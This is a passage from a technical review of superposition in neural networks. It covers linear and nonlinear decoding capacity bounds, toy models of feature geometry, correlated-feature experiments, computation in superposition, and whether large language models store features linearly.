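This half of the result predates the debate about language models. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) studied a method that stores a set of symbols as the sum of their random vectors. They proved that if all overlaps between the vectors are below $1/(2k)$, a threshold on the dot product identifies every member of every set of up to $k$ symbols. This condition also leads to a width proportional to $k^2\log m$.

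Garg and colleagues added a nearly matching lower bound. For a fixed tolerance, any linear scheme needs a width of at least the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

Because probes can differ from feature directions, the proof works with the matrix of all products $b_i\cdot a_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if the rank of such a matrix is too low, some off-diagonal entry must be large. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about $m/(4k)$ features. If $d$ is too small, every group contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the reading of the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

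Next they build a graph of the features, linking every pair that interferes this much. Every group of that size contains a link, so by Turán's theorem the graph must have many links. Some probe therefore picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from each of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those $k$ features pushes the reading off by more than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the requirement.

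The same limit holds when features are only on or off and the decoder only has to tell which. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the limit, because neither step can reverse the order of two dot products. If an input without the feature gives a higher dot product than an input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly.

### One linear decoder for typical inputs

The input in that proof is chosen to cause trouble. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Someone first fixes the set of active features and then draws all the directions at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $m$ readings must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Without noise, it is enough that

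$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The proof treats the interference in one reading as a sum of $k$ independent random terms, each with variance at most $1/d$. Such a sum exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$. The union bound has to cover only the $m$ readings for this one set of active features. A guarantee for every input would have to cover the readings for all of the roughly $m^k/k!$ possible sets of $k$ active features.

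Thomas and colleagues had proved the same scaling for sets of symbols in 2020, and they credit earlier authors with deriving it approximately. For on/off features with a threshold of one half, their formula gives the same numbers. Vompa extends the result to features with varying values, adds noise, and separates the interference that produces false alarms from the interference that hides active features.

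A trained network keeps the same directions for every text, so the probability of error has to be restated as a fraction of texts. Suppose a layer's directions were drawn at random, independently of the texts. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent, then on average over such layers, at most 1 per cent of texts cause an error in at least one reading. There are still sets of features that the decoder misreads, but texts rarely contain them.

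Vompa checked the formulas with 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width (up to 512 dimensions), feature count (up to 4,096) and sparsity. As failures became rarer, their measured frequency approached the value that a normal approximation predicts. The simulations used random directions, so they test the mathematics and not how trained networks behave.

### Nonlinear decoding

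A linear probe reads its feature without knowing which others are active. A nonlinear decoder can consider all the features together and work out which few of them would explain the activation vector. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides the theory. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a simple linear program can reconstruct sparse signals very accurately from a small number of random measurements. Applied to features, the program looks for the values $z'$ that solve

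$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |z'_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az' = f(t).$$

The method recovers the values exactly for every input with at most $k$ active features, given suitable directions and a width of order

$$k\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

Each step within the program is linear algebra, but the solution as a whole is not a linear function of $f(t)$.

Recovering the features is possible only if two different sets of values with $k$ active features each never give the same activation vector. If they did, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ feature directions that adds up to zero. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2005) rules this out with a condition called restricted isometry. It requires the directions to behave almost as if they were perpendicular when only a few are combined. For a particular group of $2k$ random directions, the probability that the condition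 fails shrinks exponentially in the width $d$. The logarithm of the number of such groups is of order $k\log(m/k)$, so a width of this order is enough to make failure in any group unlikely. A strong enough version of the condition also ensures that the linear program finds the right answer without trying every group.

Near-orthogonality between pairs does not guarantee this alone. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero, so a text with all three features looks the same as a text with none. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 directions can similarly add up to zero with pairwise overlaps of only $-0.00024$. This is harmless for sparse features, because all 4,097 would have to be present at once, but it shows why the theory needs a condition on sums as well as on pairs.

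Networks have many layers, so they can use more than a single dot product to read a feature. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative decoding of this general kind, though this doesn't establish that trained language models do so. A standard sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reads features with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so the linear limits apply to it.

### A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features

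Let $d$ be 4,096 and $m$ be 1,000,000. Each active feature has the value 1, and the others are 0. A threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive features if every reading is off by less than 0.5.

For a guarantee on every input, we need the largest overlap. The union bound shows that a suitable set of directions exists with

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{4\ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{55.26}{4096}} \approx 0.116.$$

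Four active features can then cause an error of at most 0.46, but five could cause 0.58. So the guarantee covers 4 active features.

The figure of 4 is close to a rounding boundary. If a single random draw must succeed with 99 per cent probability, the same inequality gives an overlap of 0.125, so four features just miss the tolerance and only 3 fit. A more exact estimate of the tail gives an overlap of 0.12, so 4 fit again. The method is also slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that one feature could have the maximum overlap with several others. Applying Vompa's tail bound to every possible set of five features shows that 5 are safe, but the same calculation fails for 6.

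For typical inputs with a failure probability of 1 per cent, Vompa's noiseless bound gives

$$k \le \frac{d\varepsilon^2}{2\ln(2m/\delta)} = \frac{4096\times 0.25}{2\ln(2\times10^8)} = \frac{1024}{38.23} \approx 26.8,$$

so 26 features can be active. Vompa's normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives 31. Demanding a failure rate of one in a million lowers the bound only to 18, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Noise costs more. If half of the tolerance has to cover noise in the activations, the bound falls to 6.

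| Decoder | Inputs on which it must succeed | Width needed | Active features in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input with $k$ active features | Nearly $k^2\log m$ | About 4 |
| One linear map | A fixed set of $k$ features, with 99 per cent probability over random directions | $k\log m$ | About 26 |
| Linear program | Every input with $k$ active features, without noise | $k\log(m/k)$ | Perhaps a few hundred |

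The last entry is only a rough estimate, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of $k\log(m/k)$. A constant of 2 would give about 250 active features.

The gap between 4 and 26 comes from inputs that a random choice of features would almost never produce. For any inactive feature in the example, the 26 features whose directions overlap most with its own each have an overlap of about 0.063 or more. If only those 26 are active, the inactive feature's reading is over 1.6, although its true value is 0. With 26 features picked at random, the error is typically 0.08.

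Even an error of 0.08 looks bad when measured by mean squared error. If a feature is active on 26 texts in a million, a decoder that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.000026. The raw dot product has a mean squared error of about 0.0063, over 200 times as large, because it is slightly wrong on nearly every text. Shi and colleagues give a general limit for uncorrelated features with equal variance. No linear readout can explain more than a fraction $d/m$ of their variance on average, which is 0.4 per cent here. Yet a threshold at 0.5 on the same dot products almost perfectly separates active from inactive features. A neuron can apply this threshold by subtracting 0.5 and passing the result through a ReLU, which sets the small errors on inactive features to exactly zero. The capacity of a layer therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured by correct decisions or explained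 variance.

Capacity can also be measured in bits. Specifying which 26 of a million features are active takes about 430 bits, or 0.1 bits per dimension. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates a maximum of about 0.5 bits per neuron for random codes of this general type, if some retrieval errors are allowed. A layer that tolerates more errors could therefore carry several times as much information as the cautious bound suggests.

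### What the bounds leave out

The bound for typical inputs allows features to be correlated, but it requires their directions to be independent of which features occur together. For example, "Christmas" and "December" can appear in the same texts often, provided that their directions are unrelated. Training does not guarantee this independence, because it sets the directions using the same data that determine which features co-occur. If 26 active features have an average overlap of 0.02 with some inactive feature, which is barely larger than the typical overlap between random directions, and all the overlaps have the same sign, the error is 0.52 and the threshold fails.

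Such alignment can also help. Vompa notes that if "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, each strengthens the reading of the other in texts that contain both. But the reading for "December" will be too high in unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". Correlations can therefore make the real capacity higher or lower than the calculated one, depending on the data and on how the network arranges its directions.

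Assuming equal feature values is also a simplification. The typical interference depends on the sum of the squared values, which the bound in the example limits to about 26.8. A single feature with a value of 5.2 would reach that limit. Weak features are also harder to read. Reading a feature with a value of 0.3 to within half its size requires a tolerance of 0.15, which allows only 2 active features with a value of 1. These cases matter in practice, since Vompa found a few extreme values among the feature activations extracted from Qwen3-4B, a language model. Normalising the activation vector doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the interference by the same factor.

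These results describe what a layer could store. They assume values for the number of features and the number active at once, and nobody has measured either in a real language model independently of the method used to find the features. Vompa states that it is unknown how much of this capacity language models use. A 4,096-dimensional space has $10^{40}$ nearly perpendicular directions whether or not the network has been trained.

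Storage may not be the tightest constraint. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with $d_2$ neurons contains only $d_2$ linear probes, so it can't extract a million features one by one unless it has a million neurons. Computing new features is also harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of logical functions. A layer can represent the outputs of $m$ such functions with a number of dimensions that grows only as $\log m$, but a network of fixed depth and width $d$ can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ of them.

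## When small trained networks share dimensions among sparse features

The capacity bounds concern directions that someone designs or draws at random, and they don't show whether training produces anything similar. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

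### The toy model

Each input is a list $z$ of $m$ feature values. Every value is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $A$, whose columns are the feature directions $a_i$, turns the list into an activation vector $h = Az$ with only $d$ entries. The network then has to rebuild the list from $h$:

$$\hat z = \text{ReLU}(A^\top h + b).$$

The transposed matrix takes the dot product of $h$ with every feature direction, so each direction serves as its own probe. The constants in $b$, called biases, shift the readings up or down. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

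$$L = \sum_z\sum_i I_i\,(z_i-\hat z_i)^2.$$

The importance $I_i$ represents how much a feature would matter in a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. The model ends with a ReLU because features in a real network usually feed into neurons that have one. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

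One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five and their directions began to overlap, starting with those of the less important features. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

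Elhage and colleagues show how a small network arranges five features in two dimensions. When trained on dense features, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

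### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

For the linear network, under simplified assumptions about the data, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|a_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(a_j\cdot a_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks when more features get directions of length one, and the second grows when those directions overlap. In a linear network, storing an extra feature never shrinks the first sum by more than the overlap increases the second, so the network stores at most $d$ features.

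Suppose features are so rare that an input almost never contains two of them. If feature $i$ is present with value 1, the linear network's reading for an absent feature $j$ is $a_j\cdot a_i$, and any value other than 0 is an error. With the ReLU, the reading becomes $\text{ReLU}(a_j\cdot a_i + b_j)$, so a negative overlap causes no error when the bias is zero. An antipodal pair has an overlap of $-1$, the most negative possible for unit vectors, and the network still recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone.

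The pentagon is less convenient because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31. A negative bias can cancel the overlap. With squared lengths of 1.45 and biases of $-0.45$, a feature with value 1 gives a reading of 1 for itself and 0 for all the others, but a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28. Training produces a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

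### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case. Two independent features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single number $h = z_1 - z_2$ stores both. The ReLU decoder outputs $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. The best linear estimates are $p + h/2$ for the first and $p - h/2$ for the second. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the readings are as follows:

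| Features present | Share of inputs | $h$ | ReLU readings | Best linear readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| First only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.51 and −0.49 |
| Second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.49 and 0.51 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are present, which has probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of its variance that the decoder explains is

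$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 89 per cent for $p = 0.1$ and 99 per cent for $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

The linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever $p$ is. The variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$. Each feature contributes half of it, and a linear decoder can't separate the two contributions. When the features are rarer, the decoder errs less often, but each feature's variance falls by the same proportion.

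As with the question feature in the plane, linear storage here needs a nonlinear readout. A threshold at $h = 0.5$ detects the first feature whenever it is present, except on the rare inputs that contain both features. A researcher who saw only a linear regression probe's $R^2$ of one half might conclude that the layer represents the feature poorly.

The same example shows why the trained networks switch abruptly between arrangements. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$. The average loss is $Ip$ if the network stores only the first feature, $p$ if it stores only the second, and $(1+I)p^2$ if it stores both. If $p$ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the network stores only the first feature for $I$ below 0.25, both for $I$ between 0.25 and 4, and only the second for $I$ above 4. Each option's loss changes smoothly, but the best option changes suddenly where two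 of the losses cross.

For each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks with two features and one dimension. They found the same three regions with sharp boundaries, which they call a phase change. Shi and colleagues mention a later exact calculation for networks without a bias, which gave a fourth region. When both features are common and important, both can get a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign, so the network confuses them.

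### Polygons, and how few features they hold

To study the arrangements more systematically, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|a_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat a_i\cdot a_j)^2},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is $a_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$. In an antipodal pair the denominator is $1+1$, so each feature gets half a dimension. Instead of spreading out evenly between 0 and 1, the values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes.

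| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A larger network contains many such shapes, in subspaces perpendicular to one another. Each feature therefore interferes with only a few others, and errors from several active features seldom add up.

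The directions within each shape are far from perpendicular, unlike the million nearly perpendicular directions that can fit in 4,096 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also report that doubling the number of dimensions only doubles the number of features learned, whereas it squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions guaranteed to fit. Thirty dimensions filled with square antiprisms would hold 80 features. The toy networks therefore show that training can produce superposition, but not that it uses the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions available in high-dimensional spaces.

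The shapes may not generalise to other models. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with a quadratic loss, where overlapping features form one large group instead of many small shapes.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Long before these experiments, researchers had noticed that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

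Take two features and two neurons, and give each feature its own neuron. Then rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The neurons' activations are now

$$0.71\,(z_1-z_2) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.71\,(z_1+z_2),$$

so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and a dot product with either one reads its feature without error. There are as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition.

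The individual entries of the residual stream have no special role. Rotating the stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the behaviour of Elhage and colleagues' idealised network unchanged, so it is unsurprising that the stream's entries are polysemantic. Individual entries do matter in a layer that applies a ReLU to each one. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy network with ten features and five neurons, features lined up with neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, but as they became sparser, some neurons represented several, and these could appear in the same network as neurons that represented only one. The solutions they show are the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting.

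Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues report work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and a training penalty that encourages sparse activity kept those features on that neuron. Evidence for superposition therefore has to show that there are more recoverable features than dimensions, not just that some neurons are polysemantic.

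### Features that occur together

In most of the toy experiments, the features were independent, unlike those in real text. Elhage and colleagues also ran a few tests with features that always appeared together. If there was enough room, the network represented them along perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with less still, it used a single direction to represent their sum. Features that never appeared together tended to have opposite directions, which lets a ReLU remove the interference between them.

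In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on data with realistic correlations between features. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and was set to 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 if not. The network had to compress each list of 10,000 ones and zeros into a few hundred numbers and rebuild the list from them.

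They found that trained networks use the helpful kind of interference that Vompa noted. For example, two features that always share the same value $z$ can be stored in one dimension with a weight of $0.71$ each. The reading for the first feature is then half its own value plus half the other's, which comes from interference, for a total of $0.5z + 0.5z = z$. More generally, if the data vary in only $d$ independent ways, a linear network with $d$ dimensions rebuilds every feature exactly, and the interference in reading feature $i$ is $(1-\|a_i\|^2)\,z_i$ once the average values have been subtracted.

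This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to $d$, compared with $m$ if each of the $m$ features had a direction of length one. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, therefore favours this solution. A very narrow layer also favours it. On artificial data with 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the directions in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in antipodal pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

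In the Wikipedia network, the months also formed a circle, with each month close to those that often appear in the same passages. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance of the month features. When "Christmas" appeared alone, its reading was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Christmas", interference from words such as "December" brought the reading closer to 1. "Beatles" produced almost no reading by itself and depended on the band members' surnames. A negative bias and the ReLU prevented false readings of "Beatles" when related words appeared without it.

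Sharing dimensions this way causes errors when features appear in unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July". In the example with two equal features, an input with only the first would give a reading of 0.5 for both. Even when a feature's direction is in a sensible place, the network may not be able to recover the feature. Prieto and colleagues found that words still clustered by meaning when the network explained less than 30 per cent of their variance.

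Helpful interference existed alongside the kind that a ReLU has to filter out. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. Linear decoders recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 fell into neither group. Similar clusters and circles appeared in a second collection of text and in a two-layer transformer that had to list the words seen so far.

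The independence assumed in the bounds for typical inputs therefore fails in these networks, where related words often have strongly overlapping directions. However, the direct evidence comes from networks that only have to copy their input, and Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each kind of interference dominates.

### Computing with shared neurons

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, each of which could be positive or negative. Since $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$, computing each absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could do this for 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network handled more than 20 by sharing neurons among them.

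In one arrangement, a neuron received the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight $-\tfrac12$, and passed its value to the first and second outputs with weights $\tfrac12$ and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second output, which should be 0. Another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

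The gap between storing and computing features that Adler and Shavit proved comes from the information that the weights must hold. As Shi and colleagues summarise the proof, a network must report, for each of $m$ given pairs of on/off inputs, whether both are on. The outputs have to appear in a prescribed order, and there are $m!$ possible orders. Specifying one of them takes about $m\log_2 m$ bits, and this information has to be in the weights. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $d$ has on the order of $d^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the width must be at least of order

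$$\sqrt{m\log m}.$$

Storing features takes less width than computing with them because random directions are enough for storage, and nothing has to specify which feature gets which direction. With few active features, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the width needed for storage but multiplies the lower bound for computing by about 1,400. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound when at most two inputs are on.

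The bound applies to a design that must be able to produce every possible order, given suitable weights. A single fixed function can need a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that checks every pair of inputs at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on. A linear readout checks whether a particular pair is on by averaging the neurons connected to both members. Other active inputs cause some false responses, but sparsity keeps them rare. For $n$ inputs that are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, although there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound because the list of pairs is fixed, so the weights don't have to encode a choice.

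Hänni and colleagues also showed that some networks with random weights already make every such pair linearly readable, with an error that shrinks as the width grows. So when a probe can read "both A and B" from a trained network, training may not be the reason.

It is less clear how often training finds efficient shared computation. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could reach by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of features in the target outputs, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixing. With a squared-error loss, the network computed half of the features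 and ignored the others. With a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled ten to twelve features, though the outputs were about a fifth too small. Sharing neurons for computation thus seems to depend on the loss more than sharing dimensions for storage does, at least in networks this small.

### What carries over to large models

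Elhage and colleagues expected large networks to have superposition, with some neurons representing one feature and others several. They were much less sure that the shapes would occur there. Superposition might also make real networks easier to attack, because overlapping directions give an attacker many small ways to disturb an important feature. In the toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed. But Elhage and colleagues noted that such attacks have other good explanations, so the vulnerability of real networks is weak evidence for superposition.

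Scaling laws provide a more quantitative argument. They describe how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of the model's size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares two regimes in a toy model. Under weak superposition, only the most frequent features are represented without interference. The loss depends on how common the neglected features are, and it follows a power law if feature frequencies follow one. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between these directions. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so the loss should be inversely proportional to the model's width, $d$.

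Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models, and their loss varied with width almost as predicted. Shi and colleagues report the fitted exponent as $0.91 \pm 0.04$, whereas the simple theory gives 1. On the fitted curve, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50 per cent in the theory.

The agreement is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and measure overlaps in the final matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. A typical vocabulary has many more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so overlaps in that matrix are unavoidable. These measurements don't show how the middle layers store features such as "is a question". The predicted exponent also changes if feature frequencies fall off steeply enough,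 though the measured token frequencies are in the range where it should be close to 1.

We also cannot infer the arrangement of the directions from the exponent. When features far outnumber dimensions, any arrangement that spreads unit vectors evenly has an average squared overlap of about $1/d$, whether the vectors are random or form small regular shapes. Shi and colleagues suggest, as a stronger test, checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

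Comparisons between models also give indirect hints of superposition. If two networks store the same features along different overlapping directions, their raw activations can look dissimilar even though their features match. Liu, Issa and colleagues derived this effect mathematically in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), then looked for it in pretrained vision and language models. The models looked more alike after sparse autoencoders decomposed their activations into features, as superposition predicts. But the autoencoders were designed to find sparse features, so part of the similarity may come from the method.

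## Why later layers and interference favour linear storage

The basic toy networks could store features only as directions, because a matrix produced their activation vectors. They therefore can't show that a network with other options would also store features linearly. Two arguments suggest that it would, one based on how a layer reads its input and the other on the interference that superposition creates.

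### Reading a feature in one step

The first argument, from Elhage and colleagues, starts from the premise that a layer begins with a matrix multiplication. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes

$$\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)$$

from the activation vector $h$. If two on/off features have directions, the neuron can choose $w$ to read both and set $b$ to $-1$. Its output is then $\text{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-1)$, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The same neuron reads the features and combines them, so reading takes no separate step. With a nonlinear code, one layer would generally have to decode the features before another could combine them.

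Writing to the residual stream works similarly, because a neuron's output scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. If a neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches a template, then a better match adds more of that vector. But this guarantees directions only for neuron activations. If two neurons compute the cosine and sine of an angle, the cosine and sine are each written along a direction, but the angle is not.

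The next premise is that one dot product is enough to use the feature. Whether it is depends on how accurately the dot product reads the feature's value. Hänni and colleagues compare two standards of accuracy in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). Under the stricter one, the reading of every on/off feature is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, 0 or 1. The sum of two readings is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the number of those two features that are present, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, a threshold at 1.5 detects when both are.

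The weaker standard requires only that some threshold separate present features from absent ones. Readings could then range from 0.001 to 10 for a present feature and from $-10$ to $-0.001$ for an absent one. One present feature at 10 and one absent feature at $-5$ add up to 5, but two barely detectable present features add up to 0.002. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* notes that with margins this small, there may be no feed-forward layer that makes "both" and "at least one" linearly separable. A perfectly accurate linear classifier therefore does not guarantee that the next layer can easily use the feature. This is a reason to keep errors small in the reading itself.

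It also supports only linear accessibility, which a feature can have without being linearly represented.

### Networks with layers to spare

Whether the extra step for a nonlinear code matters depends on how many steps and neurons the network can afford. Elhage and colleagues give an example of such a code and estimate its price. It packs two numbers $x$ and $y$, each from 0 up to 1, into a single number

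$$t=\frac{\lfloor Zx\rfloor+y}{Z},$$

where $\lfloor Zx\rfloor$ is $Zx$ rounded down. With $Z=3$, the code records which third of the range $x$ is in and keeps $y$ exactly. A network of ReLU neurons can't compute the jumps in this function, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even fairly crude approximations gave a lower mean squared error on dense, evenly spread values than storing one of the numbers or their average. Elhage and colleagues estimate that encoding and decoding would take 36 neurons in total.

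Suppose a transformer has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 60 blocks with 16,384 neurons each. Packing 400 pairs this way would free about a tenth of the dimensions and use 14,400 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the total. That seems manageable, but once a block has decoded a pair and written both numbers back to the stream, they take up two dimensions again. The code therefore saves space only while features pass through many layers without being used, which is where Elhage and colleagues thought nonlinear compression might be worthwhile.

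Elhage and colleagues doubted that nonlinear storage would be common even there. The encoder and decoder have to agree on the positions of the steep slopes, which may be hard for gradient descent to learn, although some recurrent networks do learn to encode positions in a sequence by magnitude. Superposition is also a much stronger alternative for sparse features in many dimensions than in this example. They suspected that superposition would prevail in large models, but called this "just intuition".

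Lee and colleagues report that linear probes and steering usually work best at middle layers, and several of the nonlinear representations in their survey come from the last layer. This is almost the opposite of what we might expect if the need for quick reading explains linear storage. Linear structure would then be strongest at the last layer, where only one matrix remains before the scores for the next token. The mismatch isn't decisive, because the last layer only has to make the next token easy to read, and features such as sentiment may fade there once the network has used them. But Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem, and they call the explanation from quick retrieval "largely speculative".

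### Attention multiplies activations

Attention weakens the first premise. An attention head decides how much to take from token $j$ when updating token $i$ by computing a score, which up to a constant factor is

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j).$$

Both activation vectors pass through a matrix, but the head then multiplies the results together. This lets it use some features that no single dot product can detect.

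For example, let an activation vector be $(u,v)$, where each entry is 1 or $-1$, and let the feature be whether the two signs agree. No linear probe can read this feature, but it equals the product $uv$. If an attention head's $W_Q$ selects the first entry and its $W_K$ selects the second, the score between a token and itself is $uv$, so the head uses a nonlinearly stored feature in one step. The colour of an Othello disc is a product of this kind, since it depends on whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is.

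However, the attention score only determines how much each token contributes to the head's output. The contribution itself is a linear map of the token's activation vector, so a feature stored nonlinearly generally stays nonlinear, and the neurons that receive it still start by computing a dot product. The one-step argument is therefore weaker for features that affect attention scores than for features that feed-forward neurons use.

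### How interference changes a reading

The second argument comes from a comment under *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. The commenter reasoned that if a space holds more features than dimensions, active features will interfere with one another, so the network's readings must tolerate interference. The effect of interference on a nonlinear reading depends on how strongly the feature is already present, which makes nonlinear codes fragile. Linear codes should therefore tolerate interference best.

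The premise that interference is unavoidable assumes that each feature has its own direction. Features must then overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. But the code for $x$ and $y$ stores two values in one number without any overlap. The commenter conceded that linear storage couldn't be taken for granted. Interference is still a concern for features that do have directions, and its typical size was 0.08 in the earlier example with 26 active features.

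To see why the form of the readout matters, suppose interference adds 0.2 to the amount stored along a feature's direction. One readout returns this amount and another returns its square:

| Stored amount | Linear readout | Shift | Squared readout | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 becomes 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 becomes 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 becomes 3.2 | 0.2 | 9 becomes 10.24 | 1.24 |

A later neuron can allow for the shift in the linear readout with one fixed margin, but for the squared readout the margin would have to grow with the feature's value.

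Squaring is an unfavourable choice of nonlinear readout, though. If the network stored the square of each value and read it with a square root, a value of 3 would be stored as 9, and interference of 0.2 would change the reading only to 3.03. But storing 9 instead of 3 triples the interference that this feature causes for others, so a fair comparison has to give both codes the same range.

Under that condition, a limited version of the commenter's claim can be proved. Let $z$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the network store $g(z)$, which also rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small interference $\delta$ then shifts the decoded value by about

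$$\frac{\delta}{g'(z)}.$$

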